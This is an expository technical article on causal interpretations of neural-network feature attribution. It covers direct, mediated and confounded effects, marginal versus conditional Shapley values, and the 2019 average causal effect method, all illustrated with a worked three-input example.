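# Direct, mediated and confounded effects of input features in neural network attribution

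## Confounders, mediators and attribution: the background

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A neural network takes in input features, such as a person's education and job, and returns a number, such as a predicted income. An attribution method divides that number among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. People interpret each share as how much that feature mattered to the prediction.

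That reading is simple when the features are unrelated, but they rarely are. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts income from education, socioeconomic status and job role. In the world, status influences both education and job role, and education influences job role. Education therefore affects the predicted income both as an input itself and by changing job role, which is another input. Statisticians call the first a direct effect and the second a mediated (or indirect) effect. Because status influences both education and job role, people with more education would tend to have higher predicted incomes even if education had no effect on anything. This part of the association is confounding, and a simple comparison of people with more and less education would count it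 as an effect of education.

### What an attribution is

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe an attribution as a vector with one entry for each input feature. Most methods are designed so that the entries add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. The baseline may be the output for an input of all zeros, the output for the average input, or the average output over cases from the training data. An attribution of 2 can't be interpreted without knowing which baseline was used. Methods also differ in how they define the absence of a feature. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

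Two methods serve as the standard. Shapley values go back to a 1953 paper in game theory, on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a network the players are the input features, and the analyst needs a value function v(S), which gives the prediction when only the features in the set S are "present". In the marginal version, the features in S keep their values from the case at hand, while the analyst fills in all the others from randomly chosen reference cases and averages the output:

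v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_rest) ]

Here f is the network, x_S stands for the values of the features in S, and X′_rest for the values from the reference cases. The reference cases come from the whole population, whatever x_S happens to be. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

We can switch the features from absent to present one at a time, in any order. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the prediction when we switch on i, averaged over every possible order. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

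Integrated gradients, the other standard method, needs a network with a gradient, that is, a slope of the output with respect to each input. The method starts at a baseline input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting the slope for each feature on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the bracket in front is how much that feature changes from one end to the other.

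A very small linear network is enough to compare methods. It has three inputs, C, X and M, each with an average of zero, and it computes

f = X + 2M + 3C

The case to be explained is C = 1, X = 2, M = 3, for which the output is 2 + 6 + 3 = 11. The baseline output is 0. In a linear network, the order of switching inputs makes no difference and the slope is the same everywhere, so marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients from a zero baseline both give 2 for X, 6 for M and 3 for C. Neither calculation depends on whether X causes M, M causes X, or C causes both.

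### Causal graphs and interventions

To include such links, attribution methods have borrowed a framework from Pearl (1995), *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A directly causes B, and the arrows never form a cycle. Each variable also has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random noise term. The graph, equations and noise terms together form a structural causal model. The substantive assumptions lie mostly in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow from A to B assumes that A has no direct influence on B.

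In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and so increase the yield of oats. Their choice of which plots to fumigate depends on last year's eelworm population, which is correlated with this year's. Last year's population is a confounder because it affects both the treatment and, through this year's population, the yield. The population that remains after fumigation is a mediator because fumigation reduces it and it affects the yield. To estimate the total effect of fumigation, an analyst has to adjust for the eelworm population before treatment but not for the population after it.

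For the three-input example the equations are these:

C = noise with variance 1

X = 0.8C + noise with variance 0.36

M = 0.5X + 0.6C + noise with variance 0.25

C could stand for socioeconomic status, X for education and M for job level, each measured from its average in arbitrary units. C is then a confounder of X and M, and M is a mediator between X and the network's output. The noise in each equation is the feature's own part, the variation that its causes in the graph do not explain. In the case with C = 1, the expected value of X is 0.8 and the actual value is 2, so X's own part is 1.2. The expected value of M is 0.5 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 and the actual value is 3, so M's own part is 1.4.

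An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the value x. This removes every arrow into X and leaves all other equations unchanged, while the variables downstream of X take on new values. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, contrast this with conditioning, which selects the cases in which X equals x without changing the system. For example, ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so days with low sales have less crime, but closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime.

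The example shows the same contrast. Among people who happen to have X = 2, the average of C is 1.6 and the average of M is 1.96, so the average output is 2 + 3.92 + 4.8 = 10.72. If someone set X to 2 for everybody, C would keep its average of 0 and M would rise to an average of 1, so the average output would be 4. If someone overwrote only the network's X input with a 2 and left the M input as it was, the average output would be 2, which is v({X}) in the marginal Shapley calculation. The conditional version of the Shapley value uses 10.72 instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

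### Backdoor paths and adjustment

Suppose an analyst takes a table of past cases and fits a straight line to the network's output as a function of X. The slope is 5.36. Because X and C both have variance 1, the slope is the sum of four contributions, each the product of the coefficients along a path in the graph. The arrow from X to the output contributes 1, and the path through M contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1. The path backwards from X to C and on to the output contributes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the path backwards to C and on through M contributes 0.8 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.96. Only the first two contributions, which follow the arrows out of X and total 2, reflect the effect of X on the output.

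The paths through C are backdoor paths, non-causal routes that begin with an arrow into X. The analyst has to block them to remove their contribution. Under Pearl's rules, a set of variables Z blocks a path if a member of Z is a common cause or the middle of a chain on that path. A path is also blocked if it contains a collider, a variable with two arrows on the path pointing into it, provided that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, so adjusting for one can open a blocked path. For example, a car may fail to start because of a flat battery or an empty tank. These causes are generally unrelated, but among cars that fail to start, a flat battery is much more likely if the tank is full.

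From these rules comes the backdoor criterion. A set Z is sufficient for estimating the effect of X on an outcome Y if no member of Z is a descendant of X and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X. The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

This is the adjustment formula. The equation for ordinary conditioning is nearly the same, but it weights by P(z | x) instead of P(z). In the example, the average output among people with X = 2 and a given value of C is 4 + 4.2C. Among people with X = 2, the mean of C is 1.6, so averaging over their values of C gives the 10.72. Averaging over the whole population's values of C, whose mean is 0, gives 4, which is what the intervention would produce.

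Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a medical case with 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women. Among the men, 93% of those who took a drug recovered, against 87% of those who did not; among the women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Pooling everyone makes the drug look harmful, because sex affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Adjusting for sex means weighting the men's and women's recovery rates by their shares of the whole group. This gives 83.2% recovery if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if no one does, a benefit of 5 percentage points. In a second version of the case, the third variable is blood pressure, which doctors recorded at the end of the study and which the drug itself affects. Nothing confounds the treatment here, so the unadjusted comparison is right, and adjusting for blood pressure would misestimate the drug's effect. No statistical test on the table of data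 can settle which procedure is appropriate, because that depends on whether the third variable affects the treatment or the treatment affects it.

In the three-input example, {C} satisfies the criterion. A linear regression of the output on X and C gives X a slope of 2, which is its total effect. The set {C, M} fails the criterion because M is a descendant of X. Adding M to the regression lowers X's slope to 1, which is its direct effect.

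### Direct, mediated and total effects

The total effect of moving X from a reference value x₀ to a new value x₁ is the difference in expected Y between two interventions, E[Y | do(X = x₁)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀)]. This total can hide direct and mediated effects that oppose each other. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), Pearl (2013) describes a contraceptive pill that researchers suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill's direct effect is harmful and its effect through pregnancy is protective, so the total depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant without the pill.

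The simplest way to isolate the direct part is to keep the mediator at some chosen level m while X changes. This is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y | do(X = x₁, M = m)] − E[Y | do(X = x₀, M = m)]

No analogous definition exists for the mediated part. Fixing M switches off the route through M, but there is no variable to fix that would switch off the arrow from X straight to Y. The way out is to let M take the value that it would have had under a different value of X. Write M(x₀) for the value of the mediator when X is x₀, and Y(x₁, M(x₀)) for the outcome when X is x₁ and the mediator still has its old value. Pearl defines

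natural direct effect = E[Y(x₁, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(x₀, M(x₁))] − E[Y(x₀, M(x₀))]

The direct effect is the change in the outcome when X changes but the mediator keeps its original value. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when X stays fixed and the mediator takes the value it would have had if X had changed.

Controlled and natural direct effects can differ even for a single person. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when a drug gives him a headache, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on him is zero, because he takes no aspirin when he isn't on the drug, and the drug doesn't work without it. The controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero. A doctor considering prescribing aspirin to everyone needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to know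 whether a version of the drug that causes no headaches would still work needs the natural effect.

This way of comparing outcomes is older than the notation. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, posed the problem for epidemiology. They showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the usual way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. Randomizing the exposure does not by itself separate the direct and indirect effects, even in a trial where each person goes through both conditions. Researchers can separate them if they can also block the intermediate's effect and randomize the blocking, but only when exposure and intermediate never interact to cause disease. The difficulty is that Y(x₁, M(x₀)) combines exposure x₁ with the value the intermediate would take under x₀. To observe it, one would have to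 find out how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug, then go back in time and give him the drug with that same amount of aspirin.

A neural network makes this much easier. Its output is a known function of its inputs, so anyone who knows M(x₀) can enter it alongside x₁ and compute the result. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, list four independence assumptions for estimating natural effects in a population. One of them is about outcomes in different worlds, and no experiment could refute it. When Y is the output of the three-input network, three of the four hold automatically, including that one, because once C is known, the output for any given X and M is a fixed number, which is independent of everything. The remaining assumption, that nothing other than C affects both X and M, is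 about the world, so knowing the network doesn't help justify it.

The calculation, which Chen and Lin call the mediation formula, has three steps. First, we draw a value of C from the population. Second, we find the distribution of M given this value of C and X = x₀ (or x₁, for the indirect effect). Third, we run the network on these values of C and M with the other value of X, and average its output. In the three-input example, moving X from 0 to 2 gives a direct effect of 2 and a mediated effect of 2. Each is 1 per unit of X, for a total of 2 per unit.

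Confounding enters at the middle step. If the analyst leaves out C and fits M on X alone, the slope is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.98, instead of the true coefficient of 0.5. The estimated mediated effect is then 1.96 per unit of X, nearly double the true value of 1. The error comes entirely from the estimated effect of X on M, because the network's weight of 2 on M can be read directly.

The table below shows the effects per unit for all three features, calculated in the same way. The last column shows the standard attributions for the case C = 1, X = 2, M = 3.

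| Input feature | Value in the case | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Total effect | Marginal Shapley value, and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| M | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Each entry in the last column is the feature's direct effect times its value. Using the total effect instead, to get a causal attribution, would give shares of 5.8, 4 and 6, which add up to 15.8 for an output of 11. C's contribution through X is counted twice, in the share of C and in the share of X. A method that counts mediated effects and also divides up the output exactly needs a rule for assigning this overlap.

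Raising C by 1 increases the output by 3 directly, 0.8 through X alone, 1.2 through M alone, and 0.8 through X and then M. Sometimes we want the effect along only some of these paths. Pearl defines it by letting the arrows on the chosen paths carry the new value while every other arrow carries its reference value. For the path through X and then M, raising C by 1 raises X by 0.8. M is then computed from the new X and the old C, and rises by 0.4. The output is computed from the new M, the old X and the old C, and rises by 0.8.

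Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give an example of why one might want a path-specific effect. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches, for which patients take antibiotics and painkillers. A doctor who suspects that antibiotics and AZT interact badly may want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. This is neither the direct nor the indirect effect of AZT. They prove that some path-specific effects, including this one, cannot be determined even from a full set of experiments.

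### When the parts do not add up

In a linear network, the direct and mediated effects sum to the total effect. This no longer holds if the network in the example has an added X·M term, so that it computes X + 2M + 3C + X·M. Suppose X again moves from 0 to 2, and M moves from 0 to 1 on average. If X changes but M keeps its old value, the average output is 2, so the direct effect is 2. If M changes but X stays at 0, the average output is 2 × 1 = 2, so the mediated effect is also 2. If both change, the average output is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the total effect is 6. The remaining 2 is an interaction effect, which appears only when X and M change together and so belongs to neither route alone.

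Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the remainder in a general form:

interaction = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)) + Y(x₀, M(x₀))

In the example, this is 6 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 2. The aspirin patient is an extreme case. If aspirin alone does nothing for his disease, his natural direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the drug cures him.

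With the product term, the controlled direct effect also depends on the value m at which M is held. It is 2 + 2m, so it is 2 at m = 0, 8 at m = 3 and 0 at m = −1. In the linear network it is 2 for every m.

The direct and indirect effects can be made to sum to the total by defining one of them to include the interaction. Chen and Lin do this by measuring the indirect effect with X already at its new value, as Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)). In the example, this makes the indirect effect 4, which adds to the direct effect of 2 to give the total of 6. Both versions are called the natural indirect effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace the confusion to two traditions, since the tradition that descends from Robins and Greenland uses the name "pure indirect effect" for what Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. A reader who compares numbers from different papers therefore has to check which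 value X had when M was changed. For example, Reddy and colleagues define average direct and indirect effects for a network's inputs as Pearl does, with X at its reference value for the indirect effect, but then describe the total as the sum of the two. For the network with the product term, their definitions give a direct effect of 2, an indirect effect of 2 and a total effect of 6.

Standard attribution methods divide interaction effects between features without reporting the split. For C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3, the product term adds 6 to the output, bringing it to 17. From an all-zero baseline, both Shapley values and integrated gradients give half of the 6 to X and half to M, so C, X and M receive 5, 9 and 3 respectively. The even split is a convention of the formulas and does not depend on whether X causes M, as it does here.

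How much the interaction matters depends on the network and the comparison. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions between the internal components of language models, with a component in the role of M. They ranked the components by their indirect effect with and without the interaction. When two prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When the task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15. They also prove that the interaction is zero if the two contributions simply add up further along in the network, and tends to be small when the change in input is small. They measured internal components rather than input features such as education and job role, but the algebra is the same.

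### Three questions about one feature

The question "How much does X matter?" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from answering it in one sense with a number that measures another.

An attribution can describe the network's function, meaning how the output changes when one input changes and the others do not. In the linear example, the output changes by 1 per unit of X. The analyst measures this by running the network and setting every input directly, so backdoor paths between inputs cannot distort the result. However, the network may have to process combinations that were absent from its training data, such as a senior job with no education. Reddy and colleagues classify gradients and marginal Shapley values as measures of these direct effects. Sarpong and Commey are more critical, saying that most attribution methods compute associations, which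 become causal only under assumptions that papers rarely state. The first description is defensible for the network as a mechanism, and the second for the world that produced the data. Researchers still dispute whether an explanation should treat the inputs as independent.

The question may instead be how the network's output changes when the real feature changes. If a person gets more education, her job changes too, and the network receives both changes. The effect is then 2 per unit. Computing it requires a model of how M responds to X, which usually comes from observational data, so backdoor paths can bias it. Using the slope of 0.98 for M on X gives 1 + 1.96 = 2.96, and simply taking the slope of the output on X gives 5.36.

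Finally, the question may be whether more education would raise this person's actual income. The network's properties alone cannot answer this. Suppose that income depends only on status, as 3C plus noise, and that someone trains a linear network on X alone because the records do not include C. Least squares gives X a weight of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The network's output rises by 2.4 for each unit of X, whether one changes the input cell or the person's schooling. An attribution method that reports 2.4 therefore describes the network correctly, even though education has no effect on income. The weight learned in training comes entirely from the backdoor path through C, and a network trained in a world where education raised income by 2.4 per unit would have the same weight.

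## A network whose inputs are treated as independent: the average causal effect method of 2019

A neural network is a set of equations that compute some numbers from others, so an analyst can treat it as a structural causal model and ask what happens when they set one of its inputs by hand. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build what was, to their knowledge, the first causal attribution method for neural networks. The method assumes that no input causes another. This assumption makes it simple and fast, but limits it to finding direct effects in an ordinary feedforward network, where signals run one way from inputs to output.

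### From a network to a causal graph

Each unit in a feedforward network is a function of the units in the layer before it, so the network's causal graph has arrows from each layer to the next. Chattopadhyay and colleagues remove the hidden layers by replacing each hidden unit in the output's equation with the formula that computes it, layer by layer, until the output is a function of the inputs alone. The graph then has one arrow from each input directly to the output, and the output responds to the inputs exactly as before.

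The inputs also have causes outside the network. Inputs can share such a cause, so they may be correlated, but the graph has no arrows between them. The 2019 paper justifies omitting these arrows with the example of images. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but painting over one does not change the pixel next to it.

Setting an input by hand cuts all the arrows into it, including those from shared causes. The only other paths to the remaining inputs run through the output, which is a collider and blocks them, so the remaining inputs keep the distribution they have in the data. The proof is sound, but it assumes that there are no arrows between inputs.

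The average causal effect of setting input i to the value α is

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[ f | do(xᵢ = α) ] − baselineᵢ

The first term is the average output when input i is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is the average of this term over all values of α between the input's minimum and maximum, weighted equally. If the first term is the same for every α, the effect is zero. An analyst with a meaningful reference value can use that for the baseline instead.

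In the three-input example, if each input's range is symmetric around zero, the baselines are 0 and the effects of C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3 are 3, 2 and 6. These effects equal the marginal Shapley values and the integrated gradients.

If the network had the added X·M term, the three average causal effects would no longer add up to the output. They would still be 3, 2 and 6, which total 11, but the output for this case would be 17. The method attributes the 6 from the product to neither X nor M because it averages the effect of X over a population in which M is 0 on average, and likewise for M.

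Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept that the effects they compute need not add up to the output. They regard it as a bias when an attribution depends on the values of other inputs. In their example, f = ab with a baseline of a = b = 2. When a = 3, the integrated gradients attribution for a is about 3.5 if b is 5 and about 51 if b is 100, which they call misleading because a is the same in both cases. However, moving a from 2 to 3 changes the output by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so someone who wants to explain a single prediction has good reason to want different numbers. The average causal effect instead describes how a feature affects the network's output across the population.

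### The Taylor approximation

The obvious way to find E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] is to overwrite input i with α in every training case, run the network on all of them and average the outputs. This takes a full pass through the data for every value of α. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network around a single point μ, which has α as its i-th entry and the average of each other input elsewhere. A second-order Taylor expansion describes the network near μ by its value, slopes and curvatures there:

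f(x) ≈ f(μ) + ∇f(μ)·(x − μ) + ½ (x − μ)ᵀ H (x − μ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. When we average over the data, the slope term disappears because the inputs deviate from their own means by zero on average. The products of deviations become covariances, which leaves

E[ f | do(xᵢ = α) ] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

Every covariance that involves input i is zero, since that input is now a constant. The other covariances are the same as in the training data, so the analyst computes them once and reuses them for every α.

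In the network with the X·M term, the only curvature is between X and M, and it equals 1. With C set to 1, f(μ) is 3. The covariance of X and M is 0.98, so the average output is 3.98. This result is exact because the function is quadratic. For a deep network the formula is an approximation, and it can be poor if the network behaves differently far from the average input. The derivation also assumes smooth activation functions, but the network in the paper's first experiment used ReLU units, which make its function piecewise linear. The linear pieces have no curvature, so the correction term misses the bends between them.

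Computing a full Hessian is slow with many inputs. The method avoids this by taking small steps from μ along the main directions of variation in the data and measuring how the output curves. On a network with four hidden layers for handwritten digits, this cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. The method then fits a polynomial to the results for a range of α values, which gives the effect of any other value without running the network again.

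### What the experiments tested

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained a small network to distinguish three species of iris by petal and sepal length and width. The fitted curves showed that small petals favoured a prediction of setosa, medium ones versicolor and large ones virginica. For petal width, the regions with strong positive effects matched the thresholds in a decision tree trained on the same data.

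A simulation allowed a more direct check. It used sequences of at least ten numbers in which only the first three depended on the class. These were all around 1 for one class and around −1 for the other, while the remaining numbers were noise around 0. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. The average causal effect of the third number was zero, but integrated gradients gave it a positive attribution. These conflicting results were tested by replacing one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 classifications, and replacing the second changed 9. Replacing the third changed none and left the average error unchanged.

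The 2019 paper concludes that the network ignored the third number and that correlations between inputs caused integrated gradients to wrongly give it a nonzero attribution. The correlations cannot be the direct cause, because integrated gradients never uses the training data's distribution and always gives zero to an input that the function does not depend on. The output must have responded to the third number somewhere between the baseline and the actual input, though not enough to change a classification.

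The third experiment used NASA flight records. The network predicts the next moment of a flight and then takes that prediction as an input, so earlier inputs affect later ones. To account for this, the method sets a value at one moment, lets the network generate the moments that follow, and recomputes the means and covariances from the results. The effect then includes whatever passes through the later inputs, so this is the only setting where the method captures mediated effects. The evidence comes from visually comparing two flights, one normal and one that landed on a slippery runway. In the slippery-runway flight, lateral acceleration a minute after touchdown depended strongly on acceleration, pitch and roll up to seven seconds earlier, which agreed with the flight recorder report. The normal flight showed no such pattern, and integrated gradients showed no clear difference between the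 two.

The last of the four experiments used a network that draws handwritten digits from 20 inputs, ten for the choice of digit and ten for variations in style. Choosing a digit brightened that digit's pixels, while one style input rotated the digit and another scaled it. The style inputs are independent by design, so their direct and total effects are the same. None of the experiments had separate real-world features in which one is known to cause another, such as education and job level, so none could show what the method misses in such cases.

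### Three answers for the same change in X

When X moves from 0 to 2 in the three-input example, the average causal effect method gives a change of 2 in the output. Comparing people with X = 2 to people with X = 0 gives a difference of 10.72, of which 6.72 comes through the confounder C. Raising everyone's X from 0 to 2 in the world, so that M responds, gives a change of 4.

The method therefore removes mediated effects as well as confounding. It omits the most for features early in the causal order, such as C, which it assigns an effect of 3 when the total effect is 5.8. Marginal Shapley values have the same limitation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) splits each feature's contribution into a direct and an indirect part, and the indirect part is zero for marginal Shapley values.

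### Numbers in the input and features in the world

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that there are no arrows between inputs, which they say holds in many applications. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this holds for any prediction function, provided that we are clear about what the inputs are. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's education, from the number that someone enters into the network for it. The real features may cause one another in any way, but each determines its own entry, and the entries affect only the output. Changing the education entry therefore leaves the job entry unchanged, even if education affects people's jobs.

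In recorded data, a backdoor path still runs from the education entry to the output through the person's real education, her real job and the job entry. Overwriting the education entry cuts the arrow from real education, so no backdoor path remains. The average output after overwriting equals the marginal average, and computing it requires knowing only that the entries cause the output, not the causal graph of the real features.

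However, people usually want to know the effect of the real feature, and more education also changes a person's job. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, gives a small example of how the effect depends on what is held fixed. Let X₁ and X₂ each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the network's output be X₂. If X₂ stays fixed when X₁ changes, X₁ has no effect. But suppose X₂ was generated as X₁ times another random sign Z. The output is then X₁·Z, so changing X₁ while Z stays fixed flips it. The network and the data are the same in both cases.

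Janzing and colleagues are right if we want to know how the program responds to its input, for example when an engineer checks whether a network uses a certain field at all. But if we want to know how the prediction for a person would change if their education changed, the reply is right.

The argument about entries also applies only when the features being explained are the network's own inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, but a user may want to know how an object's shape affects the prediction. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that we can no longer assume there is no unmeasured confounding between such high-level features and the prediction.

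### Marginal or conditional averages

Janzing and colleagues were responding to a confusion in SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined an absent feature by the conditional average, which uses only cases that match the present features. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal average. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered this a mistake because they thought the marginal average was already the right quantity.

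Their main example is the function f = x₁ with two binary inputs that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The function ignores x₂, but when both inputs are 1, the conditional Shapley value of x₂ is 0.25 because knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output. Its marginal Shapley value is 0.

They also ran simulations with linear models, comparing both kinds of Shapley value with each feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average. The marginal values were closer to this product, both on artificial data and on smartphone recordings of human movement. But the product is the feature's direct effect, so using it as the benchmark assumes that an attribution should measure the direct effect, which is the point in dispute.

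The three-input example shows how far apart the two versions can be for the case C = 1, X = 2, M = 3.

| Input feature | Marginal Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value | Total effect × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | −0.35 | 5.8 |
| X | 2 | 3.96 | 4 |
| M | 6 | 7.39 | 6 |
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 15.8 |

The conditional value of C is negative, even though C is above average and raises the output both directly and through X and M. This is because people with X = 2 and M = 3 have an average C of about 2.2, so learning that this person's C is only 1 lowers the expected output from about 14.6 to 11. The value is a reasonable measure of what we learn from C once we know X and M, but it is not an effect of C.

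Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, later tried to settle the matter. For a linear function β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ of two standardized features with correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of X₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

If β₁ is zero, this still leaves ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld then shows that the conditional values are the average of two causal attributions, one for a graph where X₁ causes X₂ and one where X₂ causes X₁. He concludes that the conditional approach treats every correlation as causation in both directions, and that analysts should prefer the marginal approach.

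The averaging is expected, because with two features every Shapley value is an average over the two orders in which they can enter. The causal content comes from reading "X₁ enters first" as "X₁ causes X₂". Rozenfeld's argument is therefore decisive against presenting conditional Shapley values as effects, but it has less force against using them to describe what can be inferred about the output from a feature's value.

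The marginal approach still produces unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. He regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation. It matters less to an engineer who wants to know how the program behaves on strange inputs than to someone whose explanation depends on the program giving sensible outputs for them.

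Other papers make the choice depend on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications to argue that neither average is right in general. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends the marginal distribution for explaining a model, the conditional one for explaining the system in which the model works, and the distribution under an intervention for explaining that system's causal processes. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

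### When the analyst only has records

Overwriting an input requires access to the network. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, wanted a method that needs only a table of inputs and the corresponding outputs. Such a table contains all the backdoor paths between entries, so the analyst has to adjust for them. Khademi and Honavar take each input in turn as the treatment and weight the cases so that the treatment is no longer related to the other inputs. They then use the weighted data to estimate the output as a function of the treatment. They compare six ways of computing the weights.

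In the three-input example, this means adjusting for C and M, which recovers the direct effect of X, as overwriting does. If the table includes all of the network's inputs, there can be no hidden confounder, because the inputs together determine the output. If the table lacks C, a regression on X and M gives X a slope of 1.73.

Even with a complete table, the method needs enough variety in the data. Khademi and Honavar tested it on 1,000 sequences from the simulation described above, in which only the first three of twelve numbers depend on the class. All six estimators found significant effects for these three. They report no effect for the other nine, although four estimators gave the twelfth number a p-value of 0.04, below their threshold of 0.05. One false positive in nine tests is not unusual.

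The result for the third number is more troubling. Khademi and Honavar write that they used the network from the 2019 experiments and that their findings agree with the earlier ones. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues had found that their network ignored the third number. If it was the same network, all six estimators gave significant estimates, between 0.54 and 2.26, for an effect that did not exist. The first three numbers are either all near 1 or all near −1, so the table has almost no cases in which the third differs from the other two, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

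The same problem appears in Khademi and Honavar's study of a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 measurements of the voice. The estimated effect of age was between 15.2 and 16.8 with every estimator. For one measure of irregularity in the voice, the estimates ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, and both positive and negative estimates were statistically significant. Khademi and Honavar advise trusting an attribution only if the estimators largely agree, but in the simulation all six agreed about the third number.

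They also say that the method works for any model that an analyst can run on inputs she chooses. Such an analyst doesn't need to adjust for confounders, because she can overwrite the input and average the outputs. Estimating the effect from records requires extra assumptions, which are justified only when she cannot run the model.

### When the model's response is also an effect in the world

The effects described so far are on the network's output, but under some conditions the same calculation also gives the effect of a real feature on the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from the partial dependence plot, a standard chart of a model's average output as one feature takes different values and the others vary as in the data. The curve is E[f | do(xᵢ = α)] from the average causal effect method, before subtracting the baseline. Zhao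 and Hastie noticed that its formula is identical to Pearl's backdoor adjustment formula, with all the other features as the adjustment set.

The plot therefore shows the real total effect if the model predicts the outcome's expected value well and the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion, which rules out any descendant of the feature in question. The analyst needs a causal graph to check the criterion.

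Suppose the three-input network predicts real income perfectly, and C, X and M are the only systematic causes of income. The plot for M has a slope of 2, which is the real total effect of M, because C and X block the backdoor paths and M affects neither of them. The plots for X and C show only direct effects, because their mediators are among the other inputs. A plot can therefore show the real total effect only for a feature that affects no other input.

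Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not cause any other recorded feature, such as crime, the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. In three models, predicted prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from confounders missing from the data.

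They also cite a model that predicted lower mortality from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where better care protected them. The prediction matched the records, and asthma did lower the risk under this policy, but intensive care mediated the effect. Using the prediction to decide who needs intensive care would therefore deny these patients the treatment that kept them alive.

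Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less. They want to know only whether a feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. Their measure is the average change in the prediction when a yes-or-no feature switches from 0 to 1 and all others stay fixed. They prove that it is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under four conditions:

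- the independences in the data match those in the causal graph
- the model reproduces the outcome's conditional probabilities precisely
- there are no unobserved variables
- the outcome does not cause any of the features

The method does not require an analyst to know how the features affect one another, which is often the hardest part of the analysis. But it does not measure mediated effects, so a feature that acts only through other features gets an attribution of zero.

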